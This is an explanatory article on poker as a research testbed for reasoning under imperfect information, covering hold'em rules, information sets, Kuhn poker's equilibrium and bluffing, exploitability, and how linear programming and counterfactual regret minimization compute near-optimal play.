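# Poker as a testbed for automated reasoning under imperfect information

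## Why is poker hard for a machine?

Poker is a family of card games in which players bet on hands that they keep partly or wholly hidden from one another. Computer scientists have used it for more than thirty years to study how a program should act when it lacks some of the relevant information. In chess, the older test, players see the whole board, but a poker player has to commit chips without knowing the opponent's cards, the cards still to come, or how the opponent tends to play. Most of the research concerns Texas hold'em, and much of it covers the two-player form, called heads-up.

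### One hand of heads-up hold'em

A hand starts with two forced bets. One player posts the small blind and the other posts the big blind, which is twice as large; they swap roles after every hand. The dealer gives each player two private cards, and a first round of betting follows. The dealer then turns up three shared cards (the flop), a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river), with a round of betting after each step.

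On their turn, a player can fold, which gives up the hand and all the chips already in the pot; call, which matches the opponent's bet; or raise, which increases it. If there is no bet to match, the player can check, which passes the turn without adding chips, or open the betting. If neither player has folded by the end of the fourth round, both show their cards in the showdown, and the player with the best five-card hand from their two private cards and the five shared cards wins the pot. If a player folds, the other wins the pot without having to show their cards.

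In limit poker, the rules fix the size of each bet and cap the number of raises. In no-limit poker, a player may bet any amount from a set minimum up to all their remaining chips. The Annual Computer Poker Competition, which began in 2006 so that researchers could play their programs against each other, has used both forms. The competition restores both players' chips to the starting amount before every hand and adds up the winnings across hands (Johanson, 2013, *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*).

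Researchers count those winnings in big blinds (bb) so that results at different stakes are comparable. Margins per hand are small, so the usual unit is a thousandth of a big blind per hand, written mbb/hand. Poker players more often use big blinds per hundred hands; 1 bb/100 equals 10 mbb/hand. A player who folds every hand loses half a big blind in one seat and a whole one in the other, an average of 750 mbb/hand. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5, a general language model playing without poker aids, lost 132 mbb/hand to the strong program GTOWizard.

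### What a player does not know

The shuffled deck brings chance into poker, but chance alone has not been much of an obstacle for programs. In backgammon, dice determine which moves are available, and both players see the dice. A program can consider every possible roll and average the results. Billings (2006) points out in his thesis, *Algorithms and Assessment in Computer Poker*, that several backgammon programs were by then at least as good as the best human players.

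Game theorists say that poker has imperfect information because players hold private cards, whereas chess and backgammon have perfect information because each player knows everything that has happened so far. In hold'em there are 1,326 possible private hands (52 × 51 / 2), or 169 types if one ignores which suit is which. A player who has seen their own two cards knows that the opponent holds one of 1,225 two-card combinations from the remaining fifty.

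Once the opponent acts, a program can no longer average over those 1,225 combinations as if they were equally likely, because people bet, call and fold according to what they hold. A large bet makes some hands more likely and others less, by amounts that depend on the opponent's strategy, which is also unknown. Billings, Papp and colleagues give an example in *Poker as a Testbed for Machine Intelligence Research*. On the river the opponent bets $20, which brings the pot to $100, and you think you have a 20% chance of holding the better hand. Calling loses $20 four times in five and wins $100 once, an average profit of $4, so calling is better than folding. If the pot were $60, the same call would lose $4 on average. The hard part is estimating the 20%, which depends on how this opponent behaves and might be close to zero against somebody who never bluffs.

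Two weak opponents can require opposite strategies. Billings notes that a player profits by calling more often with mediocre hands against an opponent who bluffs too much, and by folding more of them against one who seldom bluffs. Chess requires much less of this adjustment, since a strong move punishes a weak one whether or not the player understands why the opponent erred. Poker also provides little evidence about how an opponent plays, because the cards usually stay hidden when a hand ends with a fold. A player may never find out whether the last big bet was a bluff.

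### Information sets, strategies and ranges

The terms that researchers use for all this are easiest to see in a very small game. Kuhn poker, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1950, has a deck of three cards: jack, queen and king. Each of two players puts one chip in the pot and receives one card. The betting then runs as follows, with every bet worth one chip:

```
First player
├─ check → second player
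│    ├─ check → showdown, pot of 2
│    └─ bet → first player
│         ├─ fold → second player takes the pot
│         └─ call → showdown, pot of 4
└─ bet → second player
     ├─ fold → first player takes the pot
     └─ call → showdown, pot of 4
```

There are six ways to deal the cards, and the full game tree has a copy of this betting tree under each of them.

Suppose that in Kuhn poker the first player has the queen, the second has the jack, and the first player bets. Schmid (2021) uses this situation in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* to distinguish three points of view: the first player sees the queen and the bet, the second sees the jack and the bet, and an onlooker sees only the bet. The second player cannot tell whether the first has the queen or the king. These two possibilities form one information set, meaning all the situations that a player cannot tell apart given what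 that player has seen. The second player must choose the same strategy for both. Kuhn poker has twelve information sets, six for each player, because each player can hold any of three cards and may have to act at two points in the betting.

A strategy gives the probability of each action at each information set. It has to cover cards the player does not currently hold, and it may mix actions, sometimes betting a given card and sometimes checking it.

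If a player's strategy is known, one can work out their range, which is the probability of each hand they may hold given the play so far. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an example in which the first player always checks a jack or queen and checks a king two times in three. Before any action, the three cards are equally likely. After a check, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence) weights them in the proportions 1 : 1 : ⅔, so for an onlooker the range becomes 37.5% jack, 37.5% queen and 25% king. A second player who holds the queen can rule that card out, which leaves 60% jack and 40% king. In both cases, the check makes the king less likely, but it remains a real possibility.

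### Why a position has no fixed value

Chess programs get much of their strength from looking some moves ahead, estimating a numerical value for each position they reach, and picking the move that leads to the best value. This method requires positions to have values. Chess positions have them because the value of a position depends only on what can happen from there on.

In the last example, the first player bets the king one time in three and never bets the jack. When the second player holds the queen and faces a bet, there are three chips in the pot and a call costs one. The bettor must have the king, so a call loses a chip. If the first player also bets the jack one time in three, the second player sees the same queen and the same bet, but the bettor is now equally likely to hold the jack or the king. A call then wins three chips half the time and loses one the other half, for an average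 gain of one chip.

The value of a bet also depends on what the bettor would have done with other cards. Suppose the first player bets with the king, and the second player, who holds the queen, knows the first player's strategy. If the first player never bets with the jack, the second player folds and the first player wins one chip. If the first player bets with the jack often enough to make calling worthwhile, the second player calls and the first player wins two.

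*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) uses a variant of rock-paper-scissors to show that an action's value can depend on how often the player chooses it. In this variant, the winner takes two points from the loser instead of one whenever either player throws scissors. The best mix is 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors, and every throw earns zero on average against an opponent who uses it. A program that looks one move ahead, as a chess program does, therefore values all three throws equally and has no reason to prefer the right mix to throwing rock every time. But a program that always throws rock loses a point a round to any opponent who notices and throws paper.

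A poker program cannot start from the current position and forget how the hand got there. Schmid observes that in chess, the best reply to a known strategy depends only on what that strategy will do in later positions. In poker, it also depends on what the opponent did earlier with each possible hand, since those choices determine which hands are still likely. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid et al., 2017), the paper on a poker program of that name, points out that how much an opponent's actions reveal depends on what the opponent believes about our cards, which in turn depends on what our own actions have revealed.

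A position has a definite value if its description includes both players' ranges. Brown and colleagues explain this with an imaginary referee. Each player is dealt one card from a full deck, but only the referee may look at it. On each turn, a player announces the probability of folding, calling and raising with every card they might hold, and the referee looks at the real card and picks an action with those probabilities. Everyone can then work out how likely each player is to hold each card. The players have no private information, and a position consists of the betting plus the two ranges, which are 52 probabilities per player, or 104 in total. This game is strategically the same as the ordinary one, but the equivalence assumes that each player knows the other's strategy, which nobody announces at a real table. The conversion also turns a simple one-card game into one whose positions are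 long lists of continuous numbers.

### How large the games are

Johanson counted the size of hold'em exactly, in two ways. The first count is of game states, the different situations as seen by someone who can look at all the cards. The second is of information sets, the different situations as seen by the player who must act. There are fewer information sets than game states, and their number is the better guide to the work involved because a strategy needs an entry for each one. The table compares Johanson's counts with rough figures for other games. The go figure comes from Moravčík and colleagues and refers to decision points.

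| Game | Chance | Hidden from a player | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | dice | nothing | about 10²⁰ states |
| Chess | none | nothing | about 10⁴⁷ states |
| Go | none | nothing | about 10¹⁷⁰ decision points |
| Heads-up limit hold'em | cards | opponent's two cards | 3.162 × 10¹⁷ states, 3.194 × 10¹⁴ information sets |
| Heads-up no-limit hold'em, 200 big blinds each | cards | opponent's two cards | 6.31 × 10¹⁶⁴ states, 6.38 × 10¹⁶¹ information sets |

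Limit hold'em is a smaller game than backgammon, but when Billings wrote in 2006 that backgammon programs had caught up with the best human players, the goal of surpassing every human at poker was still unmet. Size alone can't explain this difference. Hidden cards make it harder for a program to avoid dealing with the whole game. A chess program never examines most chess positions, but before DeepStack, a poker program that could not evaluate a position in isolation usually had to work out a strategy for the entire game before the first hand. Johanson put the storage for such a strategy in limit hold'em at 33 terabytes, at one byte per action, even after merging deals that differ only in the names of the suits.

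The no-limit figure overstates how much there is to learn. The cards are the same in both forms of the game, so the whole difference in size comes from the betting. Limit hold'em has 6,378 betting sequences that lead to a decision, and the no-limit game has about 10¹⁵¹, many of which differ only by small amounts in bet size. The competition's 2009 game also gave each player 200 big blinds, but with blinds of $1 and $2 and bets in whole dollars, it had only about 1.4 × 10⁵¹ states. Raising the blinds to $50 and $100, with bets still in whole dollars, added more than a hundred orders of magnitude. Johanson doubted that a program with $20,000 to play with gains much from distinguishing a $99 bet from a $101 bet.

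### Why researchers chose it

Game theorists studied poker before computer scientists did. John von Neumann, who founded the mathematical theory of games in the 1920s, used it as his model of conflict between adversaries. He thought chess did not resemble real life, which he said consists "of bluffing, of little tactics of deception". Kuhn's three-card game, which came later in the same line of research, is small enough to solve by hand, and its solution includes bluffing.

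Few computer scientists studied poker. Nicholas Findler worked on and off for twenty years on a program for five-card draw, but mainly to model human thinking, and the program never became known as a strong player. In their testbed paper, Billings, Papp and colleagues at Alberta argued that poker deserved serious study. They said that success at chess and checkers had come from brute-force search, and that researchers could learn little more from it about machine intelligence. They listed six features of practical problems such as financial trading and business negotiation, and matched each with something in poker: imperfect knowledge (hidden hands), several competing agents, risk management (betting), modelling other agents, deception, and unreliable information. Poker does share these features, but this does not show that a method which handles them in poker will also handle them in a negotiation.

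In *The Challenge of Poker* (2002), Billings, Davidson and colleagues described Poki, the successor to their earlier program Loki, and stressed that modelling the opponent is essential to playing well. They also argued that researchers should tackle a real form of poker in full, because simplifying it risks removing the parts that make it interesting. They chose hold'em at tables of up to ten players.

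Researchers kept the real game, with its full deck and four betting rounds, but over the following decade heads-up (two-player) play became the common testbed. This dropped one of the six features on the Alberta list, the presence of many competitors at once. Schmid explains the theoretical appeal of heads-up play. When there are two players and one wins exactly what the other loses, there is a strategy that cannot lose on average against anybody, provided the players alternate seats, and it can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the game. That guarantee does not hold with three or more players.

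## What is good play when cards are hidden, and why does it include bluffing?

A poker player who knew the opponent's exact strategy could calculate the best response, which is the strategy that wins the most on average against it. At a real table the opponent's strategy is unknown, and a best response to a wrong guess can lose heavily. Game theorists therefore look for a strategy that holds up against every opponent, including one who knows it.

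### Equilibrium, value and exploitability

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy, so each strategy is a best response to the others. Every finite game has at least one, provided players may randomise.

Heads-up poker is also zero-sum, which means that one player wins exactly what the other loses. John von Neumann proved the central result about such games, the minimax theorem, in 1928. Write u(x, y) for the first player's average winnings when the first player uses strategy x and the second uses strategy y. The theorem then reads:

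```
max over x of ( min over y of u(x, y) )  =  min over y of ( max over x of u(x, y) )  =  v
```

On the left, the first player openly commits to a strategy and the second picks the most damaging reply. On the right, the second player commits first. In rock-paper-scissors without randomising, whoever commits first loses every round, so the two sides are −1 and +1. If players may randomise, the one who commits first can announce that they will play each move a third of the time and lose nothing on average, so both sides are zero. By the theorem, the two sides are always equal when players may randomise, and their shared value, v, is called the value of the game.

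An equilibrium strategy therefore earns at least the game's value on average, even if the opponent knows the strategy in advance. According to Brown and Sandholm (2019), if two players separately compute different equilibria, their strategies still form an equilibrium together. With three or more players, separately computed equilibrium strategies may not.

Most strategies earn less than the game's value against some opponent. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) defines a strategy's exploitability as how far it falls short of that value against an opponent who plays the best response to it. An equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability, while always throwing rock in rock-paper-scissors has an exploitability of one point a round.

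### A single bet on the river

The simplest case that produces bluffing has one bet and no cards to come. Ferguson and Ferguson analyse it in *The Endgame in Poker*. The pot holds P chips. One player, the bettor, holds a winning hand with probability w and a losing hand otherwise, and knows which it is. The opponent knows only w. The bettor may check, in which case the better hand takes the pot, or bet B chips, after which the opponent calls or folds.

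The bettor should always bet a winning hand, since betting cannot earn less than checking. The question is how often to bet a losing one. Let q be the share of bets that are bluffs. A call wins P + B chips against a bluff and loses B against a winning hand, so calling and folding are equally good when

```
q(P + B) − (1 − q)B = 0,   which gives   q = B / (P + 2B)
```

The opponent has a similar problem. Let c be the probability of a call. A bluff wins P chips if the opponent folds and loses B if the opponent calls, and a losing hand that checks wins nothing. Bluffing and checking are equally good when

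```
(1 − c)P − cB = 0,   which gives   c = P / (P + B)
```

Only this pair of numbers is stable. If the bettor bluffs more than q allows, the opponent does best to call every time, and every bluff loses. If the bettor bluffs less, the opponent can fold every time and lose no more money to winning hands. If the opponent calls less often than c, the bettor does best to bluff with every weak hand, and if the opponent calls more often, the bettor has a reason to stop bluffing.

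| Size of bet | Share of bets that are bluffs | How often the opponent calls |
|---|---|---|
| Half the pot | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| The pot | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Twice the pot | 2/5 | 1/3 |

Larger bets should include a larger share of bluffs, because a caller who has to pay more needs to win more often. The formula for q also gives the chance of winning at which any call breaks even. For the $20 bet into an $80 pot in the previous section, that is 20/120, or one in six, so a 20% chance was enough to call.

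Suppose the pot and the bet are both 100 chips and the bettor has the winning hand 40% of the time. For a third of all bets to be bluffs, the bettor has to bet one losing hand in three, because the winning hands make up 40% of all deals and the bluffs then make up 20%. The next table gives the bettor's average share of the pot, in chips, when the opponent replies as well as possible.

| Bettor's strategy | Opponent's best reply | Bettor's average |
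|---|---|---|
| Never bluff | always fold | 40 |
| Bluff with one losing hand in three | calling and folding do equally well | 60 |
| Always bluff | always call | 20 |

The bluffs in the middle row earn nothing on average, because half of them win 100 chips and half lose 100. The extra 20 chips come from the winning hands, which now get called half the time because an opponent who always folded would lose to every bluff.

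But if w reaches (P + B)/(P + 2B), which is two thirds for a pot-sized bet, the bettor can bet every hand and the opponent should always fold. Below that point, the calling frequency doesn't depend on w.

Bluffing becomes more common when a second bet is still to come. Ferguson and Ferguson work out the case of two pot-sized bets in a row, with no change to the hands between them. In their solution, the opponent still calls each bet half the time, but five of every nine first bets are bluffs. The bettor then gives up on three fifths of the bluffs that get called, so bluffs make up the usual third of the second bets. Calling the first bet is less attractive than it looks because the caller may have to call a second bet to see the hand.

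The model requires both players to assign the same value to w, but players in a real hand don't agree that closely. The value depends on all the earlier betting, and the opponent's own cards also give information about what the bettor can hold. In Kuhn poker, the three-card game from the previous section, the players' cards give this kind of information too, but the solution is still short enough to work out by hand.

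### Kuhn poker solved

In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, Kuhn counts 27 non-random strategies for the first player and 64 for the second. Most of them contain obvious mistakes. A player facing a bet should never call with the jack, which cannot win, or fold the king, which cannot lose. The second player should also bet the king after a check. Both players should check the queen when they can, because if they bet it, an opponent with the jack will fold and one with the king will call.

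That leaves five open choices: how often the first player opens with the jack and with the king, how often the first player calls with the queen after checking, how often the second player bluffs with the jack after a check, and how often the second player calls with the queen. The full solution is:

| Card | First player, opening | First player, facing a bet after checking | Second player, after a check | Second player, facing a bet |
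|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | bet with probability a | fold | bet with probability 1/3 | fold |
| Queen | check | call with probability a + 1/3 | check | call with probability 1/3 |
| King | bet with probability 3a | call | bet | call |

The first player has infinitely many equilibrium strategies, one for each value of a from 0 to 1/3, while the second player has only one.

Each entry comes from making the other player indifferent, as on the river. With a pot of two and a bet of one, the river formulas require that one bet in four be a bluff and that the other player call with two thirds of hands.

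- A second player who holds the queen and faces a bet is up against a jack or a king. One bet in four is a bluff if the first player bets the king three times as often as the jack, hence a and 3a.
- A first player who holds the queen and faces a bet is in the same position. The second player always bets the king, so must bet the jack one time in three.
- A first player who bluffs with the jack meets a queen or a king equally often. The king always calls, so the queen has to call one time in three to bring the total to two thirds.
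- A second player who bluffs with the jack meets either a queen, which the first player always checks, or a king, which the first player checks with probability 1 − 3a. A bluff wins two chips against a fold and loses one against a call. If the queen calls with probability c, the bluff breaks even when 2(1 − c) − c − (1 − 3a) = 0, which gives c = a + 1/3.

The first player can choose a because betting the king and checking it are worth the same. Betting earns an extra chip when the second player calls with the queen, and checking earns one when the second player bluffs with the jack. Each happens one time in three. The first player can therefore check the king as often as desired, as long as the play of the jack and queen is adjusted to match.

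The value of the game is easiest to calculate when a = 0, meaning the first player never opens the betting. The last column shows the first player's average gain or loss in chips, including the chip paid at the start.

| First player | Second player | What happens | First player's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | both check | −1 |
| Jack | King | second bets, first folds | −1 |
| Queen | Jack | second bluffs one time in three; first calls one bluff in three | +2/3 |
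| Queen | King | second bets; first calls one time in three | −4/3 |
| King | Jack | second bluffs one time in three; first calls | +4/3 |
| King | Queen | both check | +1 |

The first player's expected results for the six equally likely deals add up to −1/3 of a chip, so the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. Every other permitted value of a gives the same result. Kuhn suggests that the disadvantage comes from having to act first.

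### Why bluffing needs no psychology

The second player bets the jack one time in three because of the size of the pot, the size of the bet and the cards the first player can hold. The solution doesn't involve nerves, reputation or reading a face, although Kuhn wrote that people generally thought psychological aspects such as bluffing made poker impossible to analyze mathematically. Changing the pot, the bet or the possible cards changes the bluffing. Kuhn also solved the game with a bet of two chips instead of one, and that version has an equilibrium in which nobody bluffs. If the first player checks every hand, they hold the king half the time when the second player has the jack. A two-chip bluff into the two-chip pot is therefore called half the time even if the first player always folds the queen, so it only breaks even.

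In the standard game, an opponent can exploit any fixed rule for playing the jack and queen. If the second player always bluffs with the jack after a check, the first player should call with every queen. The second player should then stop bluffing, the first player should stop calling, and bluffing becomes profitable again. Only randomising at the right rates breaks this cycle. A player who does so can make the probabilities public and needs to hide only the card and the outcome of the random draw.

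The randomness in bluffing can come from the deal instead of the player. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's model of poker, which has many possible hands, the first player bets with high and low hands and checks with those in between. Each hand has a fixed action, so whether the player bluffs depends only on the cards dealt. Norman, in *Bluffing as a mixed strategy*, shows that this solution no longer holds once the first player can choose among many bet sizes, and gives a solution for that case in which the player bluffs at random with low hands.

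Human players find this kind of mixing hard to do. Darren Elias, a professional who played against the program Pluribus, told Carnegie Mellon University in 2019 that the program's "major strength is its ability to use mixed strategies".

### What equilibrium play guarantees

In Kuhn poker, an equilibrium player loses at most 1/18 of a chip per hand on average in the first seat and wins at least 1/18 in the second, so a player who alternates seats cannot lose on average. This guarantee makes heads-up poker attractive to theorists. It holds only on average, so bad luck can still cause a long losing run. It also doesn't account for the fee that a casino or website takes from the pot, which makes two equilibrium players both lose money on average.

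In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy neither wins nor loses on average. In poker it can win. Brown and Sandholm point out that in a complicated game it is hard even to tie with an equilibrium player, because opponents lose by choosing bad actions. But an equilibrium strategy is not designed to win as much as possible. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) calculated exactly how many chips per hand several simple Kuhn poker players lose to an equilibrium strategy and to a best response, averaged over both seats.

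| Player | Loses to equilibrium play | Loses to a best response |
|---|---|---|
| "Folder": never bets or calls | 0.144 | 1.000 |
| "Always bets queens": bets every queen, never bets a king | 0.166 | 0.217 |
| "Calling station": bets only kings, calls almost every bet | 0.096 | 0.375 |
| "Maniac": bets every jack and king, calls with every queen | 0 | 0.250 |
| "Nit": bets and calls only with the king | 0 | 0.250 |

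The right-hand column shows each player's exploitability. Equilibrium play wins about a seventh of the maximum possible against the folder. It wins nothing from the maniac or the nit, although both make mistakes that an observant opponent would soon notice.

Equilibrium strategies that are equally safe against a perfect opponent can also differ in how much they win against a weaker one. The strategy with a = 0 breaks even in the first seat against the folder, while the one with a = 1/3 wins 2/9 of a chip per hand because it bets more often and the folder folds to every bet.

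A player who pursues the larger win gives up that safety. One best response to the nit bets after every check, opens with the jack and king, and calls only with the king. It wins a quarter of a chip per hand from the nit, but an opponent who worked out this strategy could win half a chip per hand from it.

### Two kinds of error

The zeros in the table come from the distinction that Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) draw in *GTO Wizard Benchmark* between expected-value mistakes and frequency mistakes. This distinction matters whenever somebody measures a poker player against a near-perfect one. An expected-value mistake is an action that equilibrium play never uses in that situation and that loses money even if the opponent doesn't adjust. A frequency mistake is an action that equilibrium play does use, but that the player chooses too often or too rarely.

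In rock-paper-scissors, players can go wrong only by choosing an option too often or too rarely. Against an opponent who throws each option a third of the time, a player who always throws rock does as well on average as a perfect player. Always throwing rock loses on average only if the opponent throws paper more often than scissors.

Kuhn poker has both kinds of mistake. Folding the king to a bet is an expected-value mistake that costs three chips. Opening with a bet on the queen is a less obvious one. Against an equilibrium second player, it loses half a chip on average, while checking loses a third, so each such bet costs a sixth of a chip. Bluffing with every jack in the second seat is a frequency mistake. Equilibrium play bluffs with only some jacks, but against an equilibrium first player, bluffing and checking with a jack earn the same on average. The maniac and the nit make only frequency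 mistakes, so an equilibrium opponent gains nothing from them.

In hold'em, one habit can lose money both to opponents who exploit it and to those who never notice it. PokerNews' *What Is GTO Poker?* (2026) describes a player in the big blind who re-raises only with a pair of aces and just calls with every other strong hand. ("GTO", for "game theory optimal", is poker players' name for equilibrium play.) The re-raise reveals the aces, which an attentive opponent can exploit. But the player loses money even if the opponent never notices, because re-raising with kings, queens or ace-king would have earned more than calling.

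Provost and colleagues note that expected-value mistakes are hard to avoid entirely in a game as complex as poker. They acknowledge that their benchmark, in which programs play against a fixed approximation of equilibrium, detects only these mistakes. GPT-5.5 lost 132 mbb/hand through such mistakes to GTOWizard, which was not looking for weaknesses. An opponent that did look for them could have won more.

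## How does a program compute near-perfect play?

The full solution of Kuhn poker fits in a table with three rows, but heads-up limit hold'em has about 3 × 10¹⁴ information sets. The right probabilities at each one depend on the probabilities at many others, so an algorithm has to work them all out together. Researchers first used linear programming, which could solve games with up to a few million information sets. They solved limit hold'em with a later algorithm, counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), in which a program improves by playing against itself.

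### Linear programming and the sequence form

A linear program asks for the numbers that maximise a weighted sum, subject to limits on other weighted sums. Standard software solves such problems efficiently. The oldest way to write a game as a linear program treats each complete non-random strategy as a single choice and lists the average result of every pair of opposing strategies in a matrix. For Kuhn poker, the matrix has 27 rows and 64 columns.

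Koller and Pfeffer, in *Generating and Solving Imperfect Information Games*, show how quickly this matrix grows. In Kuhn poker with n cards instead of three, one player has 3ⁿ non-random strategies and the other has 4ⁿ, so eight cards give a matrix with about 430 million entries. Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards and two betting rounds, has only 288 information sets but more than 10⁸⁶ non-random strategies.

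Using the probability of each action as the unknowns would need far fewer numbers. But the probability that a player checks a king and then calls a bet is the product of two such unknowns, and a linear program cannot contain products of unknowns. The sequence form, which Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel presented in 1994, gets around this by making the product itself the unknown. (I. V. Romanovskii had published the idea in 1962, but few people knew of it until the 1990s.) Each unknown is the weight of a sequence of one player's own actions. For the first player in Kuhn poker with a king, the constraints are:

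```
x(bet) + x(check) = 1
x(check, call) + x(check, fold) = x(check)
```

In the equilibrium where the first player bets a king half the time, x(check) is 1/2. The player always calls after checking a king, so x(check, call) is also 1/2. Dividing x(check, call) by x(check) gives the probability of calling, which is 1. This works as long as players remember their own earlier actions.

The average winnings are now a sum of terms, each containing one unknown from each player. If one player's strategy is fixed, the sum is linear in the other player's unknowns. Linear programming duality then turns the search for the strategy with the best worst case into a single linear program whose size grows in proportion to the game tree. With eight cards, each player has 33 sequences, so the matrix shrinks from 430 million entries to 1,089.

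Koller and Pfeffer tested the method on Kuhn poker with larger and larger decks, until the game trees had more than 20,000 nodes. Solving the largest linear program took less than ten seconds. In their solution for eight cards, the first player bluffs most often with the lowest card, less often with the next lowest, and never bets the middle cards. They expected to solve games with hundreds of thousands of nodes soon, but in 1997 they wrote of solving full-scale poker that "it is unlikely that we will ever be able to do so".

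In 2005, Andrew Gilpin and Tuomas Sandholm used linear programming to solve Rhode Island hold'em, a simplified game with 3.94 million information sets after merging deals that differ only in the names of the suits. Limit hold'em has 1.38 × 10¹³ after the same merging, about 3.5 million times as many. According to Bowling and colleagues, the memory needed by efficient linear programming methods grows with the square of the number of information sets. Limit hold'em would therefore need roughly 10¹³ times as much memory as Rhode Island hold'em.

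### Regret matching

CFR starts with a rough strategy and improves it over many rounds of self-play, called iterations. At each decision, it uses a rule called regret matching. The regret for an action is how much more that action would have earned than the strategy the program used. The program keeps a running total of regret for each action and chooses among the actions with positive totals, with probabilities proportional to those totals.

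Suppose the totals are −2 for folding, 3 for calling and 1 for raising. The positive totals add up to 4, so the program next folds with probability 0, calls with probability 3/4 and raises with probability 1/4. If no total is positive, it chooses each action with equal probability.

Now suppose that against the opponent's current strategy, folding is worth 0, calling is worth −1 and raising is worth 3. The program's mix earns 3/4 × (−1) + 1/4 × 3 = 0. Its regrets for this iteration are therefore 0, −1 and 3, which bring the totals to −2, 2 and 4. On the next iteration it calls one third of the time and raises two thirds of the time.

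Regret matching needs no model of the opponent. Whatever the opponent does, the program's average regret per iteration shrinks towards zero, so in the long run it earns at least as much as the best single fixed choice would have earned against the same opponent.

### Counterfactual regret minimization, step by step

A program could apply regret matching to poker by treating each complete strategy as one action, but in Leduc hold'em it would then have to handle all 10⁸⁶ strategies. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) showed that it is enough to run regret matching separately at every information set, provided the program measures regret in a particular way.

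The difficulty is that an action in the middle of a hand has no fixed value, so CFR calculates one from both players' current strategies. For an information set I and an action a, the counterfactual value is

```
v(I, a) = sum over all situations h in I of
            (probability that chance and the opponent lead to h)
          × (average winnings from h if the player takes action a)
```

The probability leaves out the player's own earlier actions. The calculation assumes that the player was trying to reach I, which is why the value is called counterfactual. Each iteration then has four steps at every information set:

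1. Calculate v(I, a) for each action, and average these values using the current strategy to get v(I).
2. Add the regret, v(I, a) − v(I), to the running total for each action.
3. Use regret matching on the totals to set the strategy for the next iteration.
4. Add the current strategy to a running average, weighted by the probability that the player's own earlier actions lead to I.

Two iterations on Kuhn poker show how this works. In one information set, the first player has a queen, has checked and faces a bet. Both players start by choosing each action half the time. The opponent holds either the jack or the king, and each deal has a probability of 1/6. Folding loses one chip, while calling wins two against the jack and loses two against the king.

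| | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent bets after a check, with either card | 1/2 | 1 |
| Player's current strategy | fold 1/2, call 1/2 | always call |
| Counterfactual value of folding | −1/6 | −1/3 |
| Counterfactual value of calling | 0 | 0 |
| Value of the current strategy | −1/12 | 0 |
| Total regret for folding | −1/12 | −5/12 |
| Total regret for calling | 1/12 | 1/12 |

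The opponent has changed strategy by the second iteration because betting did better than checking with either card. Even bluffing with the jack was better than checking against a player who folded half of all hands.

The first player's opening has changed too. Betting the queen looked attractive in the first iteration because the opponent folded half of all kings, so in the second the player bets every queen and never reaches the information set in the table. CFR still updates the regrets there because the calculation leaves out the player's own decision to bet. The program will need those updates later, since equilibrium play always checks the queen and must then respond well to a bet.

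The fourth step instead weights each iteration by how often the player's own actions lead to this information set. The player checked half of all queens in the first iteration and none in the second, so only the first iteration counts towards the average strategy here. After two iterations, the average strategy still calls half the time.

### Why small regrets lead to equilibrium

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's overall regret is never more than the sum of the positive regrets at the separate information sets:

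```
overall regret  ≤  sum over information sets I of max(0, largest average regret at I)
```

Overall regret compares the strategies used during self-play with the best fixed strategy for the whole game. One can turn the self-play strategies into that best strategy by changing a single information set at a time, starting with the last decisions. Each change improves the result by at most the regret at that information set times the probability of reaching it, and that probability is at most 1. So if the regret at every information set is small, no fixed strategy for the whole game could have done much better.

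Regret matching makes each local regret shrink, which gives a bound after T iterations:

```
overall regret  ≤  D × N × √A / √T
```

Here D is the difference between the player's largest possible win and loss, N is the number of the player's information sets, and A is the largest number of actions at any of them. The bound shrinks with the square root of T, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many iterations. In Kuhn poker, D is 4, N is 6 and A is 2, so reducing the bound to a hundredth of a chip takes about 11.5 million iterations. This is a worst-case figure, and real runs usually need far fewer iterations.

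Low regret for both players also means that their average strategies are close to equilibrium. Suppose the first player has won an average of u chips per hand, and each player's regret is at most ε. Then no fixed strategy would have won the first player more than u + ε per hand against the opponent's sequence of strategies. A fixed strategy earns the same average against that sequence as it does against the opponent's average strategy, so the first player cannot win more than u + ε per hand against that average strategy. By the same argument, the second player cannot hold the first player's average strategy below u − ε. Therefore, if both play their average strategies, neither can gain more than 2ε per hand by switching to another strategy.

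The proof does not cover the strategies on the final iteration, which may be far from equilibrium even after a long run. Self-play can keep repeating the cycle of bluffing and calling described in the previous section while the average strategies approach the equilibrium mix.

CFR's great advantage over linear programming was that it needed less memory. CFR stores a regret total and an average for each action at each information set, so its memory use grows in proportion to the number of information sets instead of the square of that number. Zinkevich and colleagues used it on a simplified version of limit hold'em that merges similar hands. The simplified game had 57 million information sets and 1.65 × 10¹² game states, about a hundred times as many states as anyone had handled before. After two billion iterations, which took less than 14 days on four processors, the strategy's exploitability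 within the simplified game was 2.2 mbb/hand.

People favoured CFR in practice even though another family of algorithms, first-order methods, has much better proven rates than any version of CFR. Kroer, Farina and Sandholm call this gap puzzling in *Solving Large Sequential Games with the Excessive Gap Technique*. They explain it partly by the difficulty of implementing first-order methods for games like poker. Bowling and colleagues add that the excessive gap technique, one such method, does not combine easily with sampling.

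### Faster versions

**Monte Carlo sampling.** A full iteration visits every part of the game tree. Zinkevich and colleagues instead drew the cards at random on each iteration and updated only the information sets consistent with them. This reduced the number of information sets to update from 57 million to 6,378, and one processor core completed about 750 iterations a second. According to their analysis, sampling needs more iterations but less computation in total. After 200 million iterations, the program had visited each game state fewer than 2.5 times on average, and the strategy's exploitability in the simplified game was below 13 mbb/hand.

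Later versions, known as Monte Carlo CFR, can also sample the players' actions. Sampling adds noise, so a good action may look bad after an unlucky sample. Schmid and colleagues reduced this noise by comparing each sampled result with a running estimate of what it should be, which sped up convergence by orders of magnitude.

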